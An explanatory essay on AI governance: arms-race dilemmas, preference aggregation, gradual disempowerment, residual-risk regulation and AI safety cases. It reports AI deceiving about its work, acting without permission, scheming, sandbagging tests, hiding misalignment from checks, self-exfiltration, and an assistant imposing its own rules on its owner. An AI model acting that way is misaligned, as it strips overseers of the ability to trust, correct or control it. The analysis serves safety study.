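Two countries might each have a perfectly faithful AI adviser and still end up worse off than if both had ignored the advice. Suppose each country must decide whether a person has to approve every strike by its automated weapons. Removing the requirement makes the weapons faster but accidents more likely. The table gives invented values for how well one country does.

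| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps human approval | 3 | 0 |
| Country removes it | 4 | 1 |

The country gains a point by removing human approval whatever its rival does, so its adviser recommends removing it. The rival's adviser recommends the same, and both countries get 1 point instead of the 3 they would each get if both kept it. Smarter advisers would reach the same conclusion faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a similar pressure on military leaders, who may come to see keeping people in control as irresponsible if AI is faster and cheaper.

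An agreement that both countries could verify would remove the problem, and AI might help to negotiate and monitor one. But a faithful system is honest with its own principal, who could order it to deceive the other side, so neither country can simply rely on what the other's system tells it. Governments can still make some progress without AI that both sides trust. Shah and colleagues note that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

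AI developers have an incentive to skip extra safety work when it would let a competitor release first, so even a good alignment method could go unused.

The conflict could also end with one side winning. Whoever first controls AI systems that outperform people at most work might gain a lasting military, economic and political lead, and no regulator may be strong enough to restrain them. Giving everyone the same model wouldn't make power equal, because a group with a million chips could run a thousand times as many copies as a group with a thousand. Barak also worries that a single dominant company would be tempted to keep its best models to itself and use them to train their successors. He thinks competitors would push it to release them, so competition reduces this danger even though it also drives the race.

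### When "what people want" has no single answer

Principals could avoid some conflicts by sharing one system, but they would then have to agree on what it should do. Suppose three ministers must decide which patients the medicine system should put first in a shortage.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Children | The sickest | Those likeliest to recover |
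| Minister 2 | The sickest | Those likeliest to recover | Children |
| Minister 3 | Those likeliest to recover | Children | The sickest |

Two of the three ministers would put children before the sickest, and two would put the sickest before those most likely to recover. But two would also put those most likely to recover before children. Whichever group the system puts first, a majority would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

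The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, who may rank the options in any order. A voting rule has to turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent group ranking, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. No rule can do this and also meet all three of these conditions:

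- *Unanimity.* If every voter ranks A above B, so does the group.
- *Independence.* The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, and not on where they put C.
- *No dictator.* There is no voter whose preferences the group always follows.

Developers face a version of this problem when they train a reward model on many people's choices between pairs of answers. Such a model usually gives each answer a score, fitted so that

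P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If the ministers compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three options the same score. The model then predicts an even split on each pair, although two-thirds of the ministers prefer the same option in each. If they never compare children with those most likely to recover, the model infers the result from the other two comparisons. It predicts that children would win 80 percent of the time, but they would lose two times out of three.

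Even without a cycle, the scores can depend on which options the developer includes. Suppose three raters rank children first, the sickest second and those most likely to recover third. Two others rank the sickest first, those most likely to recover second and children third. If the developer asks only about children and the sickest, children win by three to two. If the developer includes all three options and compares each pair equally often, children win 60 percent of their comparisons. The sickest win 70 percent of theirs, because every rater ranks them above those most likely to recover. The sickest now get the highest fitted score, although no rater's ranking has changed, so this method does not satisfy independence.

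Arrow's theorem still allows people's preferences to be combined, and allows some methods to be better than others. In many groups, majority preferences don't form a cycle. For example, if voters are choosing how much to spend and each prefers amounts closer to their ideal figure, majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent ranking. Developers could also ask how strongly people feel, which rankings don't capture, but they would then have to decide whether "strongly" means the same thing to different people. The theorem doesn't apply to a system with one principal whose preferences are consistent.

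"Train the system on what people want" is an incomplete instruction, because someone has to choose which method to use, which options to offer and who rates them. Different choices can produce different systems from the same opinions. Giving each person a separate system would avoid the choice, but would bring back the conflict between systems that each faithfully serve a different person.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

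Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and governments currently serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
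3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies can use their profits to change laws and public opinion.
6. If all of this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to secure what they need to live.

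In the United States, wages and other payments for work have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies make what people want largely because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does that work instead, most people lose this income, and companies lose much of their reason to make what those people want.

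Governments have a reason to keep their citizens educated and content because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do so, and automated security forces would never refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has a weaker safeguard, which is that ideas that badly harm the communities that hold them have tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation.

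The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has seen a society that doesn't need human work. Their closest evidence comes from states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is a partial exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil. Pensioners are another, since they keep their influence long after they stop working, but they can still vote, and the people who work expect to grow old themselves.

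Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people direct 99 percent of an economy and AI systems direct the rest. If the human part grows by 2 percent a year and the AI part by 20 percent, then after 50 years people direct about 2.7 times as much as at the start, but less than 3 percent of the whole. They could become poorer in absolute terms if AI companies then outbid them for land and energy.

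Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy, would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Citizens of countries without AI companies may get nothing, since it is unclear why foreign governments would share the money. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many people might become full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more.

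On the same podcast, the interviewer Rob Wiblin objected that if people own all the AI systems, they also receive the profits, so it isn't obvious that they lose any income. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly expects economic power to become concentrated among fewer people, but to remain with humans. It adds that people with money will still decide which films and ideas succeed, and that people exploited by AI content will visibly do badly, which should warn others.

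This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose power, but it doesn't apply to people who own nothing. Ownership may not last, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also need a government that enforces their property rights.

### Whether honest advisers would be enough

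The most serious objection is that if every AI system is aligned, as the argument assumes, people can ask whether a decision will take away their influence and get an honest answer. A company's owners would learn that a proposed reorganisation would leave them unable to overrule its AI managers, and few would knowingly agree to it. Voters could ask which policies would weaken them, and courts could deal with the few organisations that misbehaved. Because the loss of influence is gradual, there should be time to act.

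Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may not manage to coordinate even if they notice. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't, and an honest adviser would tell it so. Similarly, governments have done too little about climate change despite decades of clear scientific warnings. They did phase out most ozone-damaging chemicals after a 1987 treaty, but those chemicals had affordable substitutes, whereas giving up AI labour might be very expensive.

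AI advisers clever enough to help ordinary people outmanoeuvre large companies may also arrive too late, when AI can already replace those people. The companies will have AI advisers too.

People may also stop checking an AI adviser's answers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains real power as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its answers determine how quickly this happens. Suppose 1 percent of an honest adviser's answers are harmful mistakes. A user who checks 90 percent of the answers, and always spots a mistake when checking, acts on one harmful answer in 1,000. If years of good advice lead the same user to check only 10 percent, the rate rises to nine in 1,000 even though the adviser hasn't changed, and a test before release would have measured only the lower rate.

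The objection therefore works well against the idea that people will drift into powerlessness without noticing, but less well if they notice and each of them still gains by going along. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. People could interrupt it through strikes, elections or regulation, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these powers to weaken, so it matters a great deal whether people use them before then.

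### Whether these are technical risks

Shah and colleagues distinguish risks that a developer can address from risks that need wider political action. They cover misuse because a developer's safeguards can reduce it. They leave out structural risks, their term for harms that no person or AI system intends and that develop slowly enough for people to respond, such as gradual disempowerment. They think these problems often need new norms or institutions and are unlikely to have a single technical solution.

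Shah and colleagues' risk categories don't cover harm that a developer wants and an obedient system causes. They define misuse as harm that a *user* causes against the developer's intent, and misalignment also goes against that intent. Harm the developer wants isn't a mistake or a structural risk either, because somebody intended it. They say that their list isn't exhaustive, but this omission is important for anyone worried about surveillance or the concentration of power.

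The best reason to call these risks technical is that a system's design determines whom it obeys and what it refuses. Engineers have to decide what happens when a user, an employer and the law disagree, and whether anyone can later see what the system did. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a personal assistant that won't let its owner buy meat because its moral rules forbid it, which subjects the owner to standards he or she may not share. The paper argues that such a design could in principle be coercive, and that whoever chose the rules would be doing the coercing. A developer who adds no such rules has also made a choice, because the system will then help whoever gives the orders.

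Most of the remedies lie outside engineering. A developer can build a system that refuses to spy on journalists, but can't stop a competitor from selling one that will. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, laws that require human oversight, faster and more representative democratic processes, and ways to measure how much influence people still have. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and to work poorly unless many countries adopt them.

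The two kinds of work also depend on each other. A law forbidding AI systems to help officials evade a court order achieves little unless developers can train systems to follow it. Shah and colleagues similarly say that better alignment techniques would let governments regulate AI using requirements that are hard to define precisely. But the same techniques would make systems equally good at following bad requirements, and more reliable obedience cannot solve the problem of choosing good requirements over bad ones.

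## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Someone also has to decide how much risk may remain once a requirement is met. Nuclear, aviation and chemical regulators have done this openly for decades. They usually set a limit that no activity may exceed, require operators to keep reducing risk even when it is below that limit, and make a named person accountable for the risk that remains.

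### Limits and the duty to go below them

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published its limits on the risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public exposed to a risk that somebody else imposes. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

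Between those levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that an operator may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Suppose a guard costing £300,000 would halve the yearly risk of death for ten workers at a chemical plant, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, for 20 years. On average it would prevent 0.1 deaths (10 × 20 × 0.0005). If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. The guard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the plant's operator would probably have to install it, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit isn't *grossly* disproportionate. If the guard cost £30 million, or 150 times the benefit, the operator could refuse.

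The "risk owner" or "duty holder" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection, and keeps a record of what was done. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The risk owner is therefore the company that profits from the release, and most of the people exposed to the risk have no say in the decision.

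Limits on the risk to each person also work less well for planetary-scale systems. If an AI system exposed 8 billion people to the "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million a year, it would kill 8,000 people a year on average. That average could mean 8,000 separate deaths every year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies. The British regulator also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. But it wrote that limit for accidents at industrial sites, not for ones that could kill everyone.

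### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must reduce the risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The steps follow the order that safety engineers already use: eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those that can't be eliminated, and give the system's operators information and, where appropriate, training.

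The article sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. Suppliers must test their systems against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, but they mostly choose the thresholds themselves. For most high-risk uses, they also carry out the assessment without an outside body. The article covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it would do little about a gradual loss of human influence across an economy.

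Article 9 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of electricity supply. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The same Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses "systemic" risks from these models. It covers released models and, in some cases, models used only internally that might get around oversight.

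Organisations that deploy AI agents will probably have to judge a good deal of remaining risk. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) describe a risk framework for such organisations, developed partly at Singapore's government technology agency. They expect significant residual risk even after an organisation has several controls in place.

### How a safety case works

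A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom.

For an AI agent that runs a national electricity grid, the main claim might be that the agent will not cause a regional blackout. The engineers could support it with these claims:

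- The agent can't change the safety thresholds. The evidence is a proof about the software that carries out its commands.
- Operators can take over within one minute. The evidence is a series of timed drills.
- The engineers have identified every important way the agent could cause a blackout. The evidence is a list of hazards and the minutes of the meetings that reviewed it.

A critic can then look for the weakest part. For example, the operators may have known when the drills would happen, or the people who reviewed the list of hazards may all have worked on the same grid. The argument also has to explain why the evidence is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises one published AI example for claiming that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and presenting evidence without an argument to connect the two.

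A safety case can also become a formality, which safety engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that it had missed the danger, partly because people assumed an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

### Arguing from tests or from the whole life of a system

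*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, argues that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. Developers and researchers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to their success in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this success is relevant only if AI safety cases use the same techniques as those industries.

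Critics mainly object that AI safety cases rely mostly on tests done at the time of release. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. A safety case should therefore begin before the system is built and continue until it is retired. For an AI model, it would cover what the developers left out of the training data, why they chose its design, how they trained it and what they do when something goes wrong after release.

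The criticism applies more to some of the work than to the rest. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues ask developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper briefly discusses a system's whole life. But Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", which leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

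Evidence from development is also weaker for AI than for engines. Engineers can calculate how a thicker turbine blade will respond to heat, but AI developers have to test a model because they can't work out in advance how a change in training data will affect its behaviour in every situation. Feakins and colleagues are right that tests aren't enough, but an AI developer may have less evidence to add to them than an engine maker does.

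The treatment of residual risk follows ordinary engineering practice. In one example, a model can help with chemical or biological weapons because its training data are too extensive for the developer to remove all the relevant material. The developer uses human preferences to train the model to refuse harmful requests, then adds another kind of training because the first is imperfect. Training on human preferences can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner may decide to accept that risk.

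Feakins and colleagues also mention an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, in which extra training reduced scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. The developer would first need to know how well the tests represent real use, since a model that recognises a test could scheme less during it, making the measured rate too low.

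Another question is who decides which harms count. One influential paper considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It is unclear whether its method would treat a model's wrong goal as a hazard if the model, in pursuing that goal, has so far done only minor damage.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts by an AI company to argue that its remaining risk is low. Its misalignment section covers Mythos 5, then the company's most capable released model, and an unreleased system called Model 2. The section concerns the danger that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, for example by secretly altering the results of safety research.

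The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the structure of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code, and a model copying itself to outside computers. It then considers three sources of risk: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in most situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations ("context-dependent"). For each source, the risk is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would tend to cause and the chance that nobody prevents that harm.

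| Anthropic's claim | Its confidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models don't have strong covert capabilities | Having them is "unlikely" | Judgement about what a model could hide |
| 2. Known misalignment does little expected harm | Harm is "low" | Observed behaviour, and judgement about how serious it is |
| 3. Models have no unknown severe, pervasive misalignment | Having it is "very unlikely" | Experiments and alignment tests, and comparison with earlier models |
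| 4. Unknown severe, context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Harm is "low" | Weaker evidence of the same kind, and judgement about what models can do |
| 5. Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "Likely" | Evidence about detection, and judgement about how a model would act |
| 6. Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "Somewhat likely" | Judgement |
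| 7. The list of threats is good enough | "Sufficient" | Judgement |
| 8. Deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk | Risk is "low" | Judgement about difficulty and motive |

None of the claims rests on measurement alone. Claims 2, 3 and 5 have the most direct evidence, because Anthropic can observe misbehaviour, run experiments and check how often it detects harmful actions. Claim 7 rests largely on Anthropic having tried to think of every serious pathway and found no others. Claim 8 rests on the assumption that few people would both want to plant a hidden goal in a model and be able to do it undetected.

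The first claim, about covert capabilities, matters most. A model has covert capabilities if it can deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to check and control it. Several other claims treat a lack of evidence for severe misalignment as evidence that the model isn't severely misaligned, which works only if a misaligned model couldn't hide its misalignment.

Suppose Anthropic initially puts the chance that a model is severely misaligned at 5 percent, and a search would find such misalignment 95 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.26 percent. Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that models can hide misalignment so well that a search finds it only 10 percent of the time. The chance after a clean search is then about 1.1 percent, more than four times as high, and about 82 percent of it comes from cases in which the model can hide.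 These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how doubt about the first claim can matter more than further work on the others.

The reasoning for Claim 3 has the same weakness. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments whose own conclusions are only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely":

- It saw no such misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways.
- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice.
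- It considers it unlikely that the training of the current models produced misalignment without any sign of it during training.
- Its alignment tests gave misbehaviour many chances to appear.

The four arguments that misalignment is unlikely all rely to some extent on misalignment being visible, so together they justify less confidence than four independent arguments would. If each argument cut the odds of misalignment to a third, four independent ones would cut them to 1/81. Anthropic also became less confident in its experiments with deliberately misaligned models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

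Anthropic states four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic realises. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations might be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects. Underestimating covert capabilities or test recognition would be especially serious, because either mistake would weaken several claims at once.

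The overall rating is "low", which is worse than the "very low" rating Anthropic gave in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. In an April update about Mythos Preview, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than for its previous models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

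A rating is also accurate only if the safeguards are running. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in the same *Risk Report* that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors over about eleven months. If residual risk had been calculated with those filters included, the result would have been wrong for those conversations, however well the filters worked when they were on.

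Outside reviewers have begun to check such ratings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

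An earlier review shows why outside checks are useful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a different part of the February document and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

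### OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of AI capability. Much of the safety evidence for one airliner still applies to the next because both obey the same aerodynamics, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked and its developers didn't plan.

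Under the guidelines, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

These vetoes would give the company several chances to stop a dangerous run, but the managers would probably miss some of the same problems because they work for the same company and read the same document.

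The proposal partly addresses the point made by Feakins and colleagues, because it starts during training instead of at release. But according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the plan far better than current practice but doubts it would be enough.

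OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four layers of protection: the model's own alignment, sandboxes, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it knows less about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gains access to the outside world. The layers may still fail together, since failures can share a cause, as earlier examples showed.

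OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. The company writes that its safety group and a board committee "may" review its decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, which does not require them to review every decision.

OpenAI has sometimes decided that the remaining risk was too high. After internal tests, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The case shows that OpenAI's reviews can stop a release, but not how many unsafe models they would let through. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because its faults would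 have made it a worse product.

Outside evaluators may eventually provide better evidence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the material its own researchers use. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

### Harms that nobody can recover from

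All these methods come from industries in which people survive the accidents and learn from them. Critics can argue that the methods therefore don't apply to extinction or a permanent loss of control:

1. Accepting a small risk is reasonable when people can repair the damage, compensate the victims and prevent a repeat.
2. After an irreversible catastrophe, people can't do these things.
3. Therefore people shouldn't accept any risk of such a catastrophe.

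Expected loss supports part of this argument. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance this year of causing either of two harms. One reduces the world's output by $10 trillion for a year, after which everything recovers. The other reduces output by $10 trillion every year for the next century. The probabilities and the yearly losses are the same, but the expected losses are very different:

reversible: 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

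irreversible: 0.01 × $10 trillion × 100 = $10 trillion

Economists usually give future losses less weight. If each year's loss counts for about 3 percent less than the one before, the irreversible harm still has an expected loss of about $3.3 trillion, more than 30 times that of the reversible one. Engineers would have to make the irreversible harm more than 30 times less likely for the two expected losses to be equal. The calculation leaves out what people could learn from a reversible accident.

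Safeguards that rely on repeated chances to notice harmful attempts work less well when the harm is irreversible. For reversible threats, Anthropic assumes that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, so staff would notice at least one and respond. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one in ten is about 97 percent. But if the first attempt does permanent damage, the chance of noticing that attempt is only 30 percent. For irreversible threats, which mostly involve a model escaping or running in secret on the company's own computers, Anthropic therefore has to argue that it would intervene before the harm happened.

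To apply ALARP to a catastrophe that ends humanity, people would have to agree on either a finite value for the harm or a separate limit on its probability. Feakins and colleagues note that such a catastrophe would seem to have infinite severity, so even a negligible chance of it would dominate any assessment. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because an owner can stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm were infinite, even the smallest reduction in its probability would be infinitely valuable, so no finite effort would be disproportionate and the owner could never stop.

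The step from the second premise to the conclusion is also doubtful, because it holds only if people have an option with no such risk. Delaying AI does harm too, and that harm can also be irreversible. If AI could help cure a fatal disease, a later cure would not help the people who died during the delay.

Suppose a one-year delay would reduce the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, but 1 million people would die for lack of medicines that AI would have produced. The delay would prevent 8 million deaths on average, so it is worthwhile. If a second year would reduce the chance only from 0.1 to 0.09 percent, it would prevent 800,000 deaths on average, while another million people would die for lack of medicines. On these invented figures, people should wait one year and then accept a risk of 0.1 percent. But if they also count the 80 billion people who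 might be born over the following centuries, the benefit of the second year far outweighs the million deaths. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore about how much weight to give future people, as well as what the delay would achieve.

Another reply is that every alternative carries some risk. A world without advanced AI would still face pandemics and nuclear war. If a careful developer with a 0.1 percent risk stops, a careless one with a 0.5 percent risk may take its place. This concern about replacement is fair for one company acting alone, but every company can believe that its rivals are more careless, and then none stops. It also doesn't apply to a delay that all developers observe.

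These replies refute the demand for zero risk, but they don't show that any particular risk is acceptable. To show that, a developer would have to compare its plan with the best available alternative, which might be a slower one. OpenAI already gives irreversible harm special attention, since one of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable."

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond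 human control. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were enough before crossing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models.

A careful company would face less competitive pressure if its rivals followed the same limits. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. Companies could still disagree about what shared standards require. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI as saying that interpreting them will require "some degree of judgment".

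OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI says that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but it hasn't proposed a way to enforce the limits. Outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published because the figures come from its internal code.
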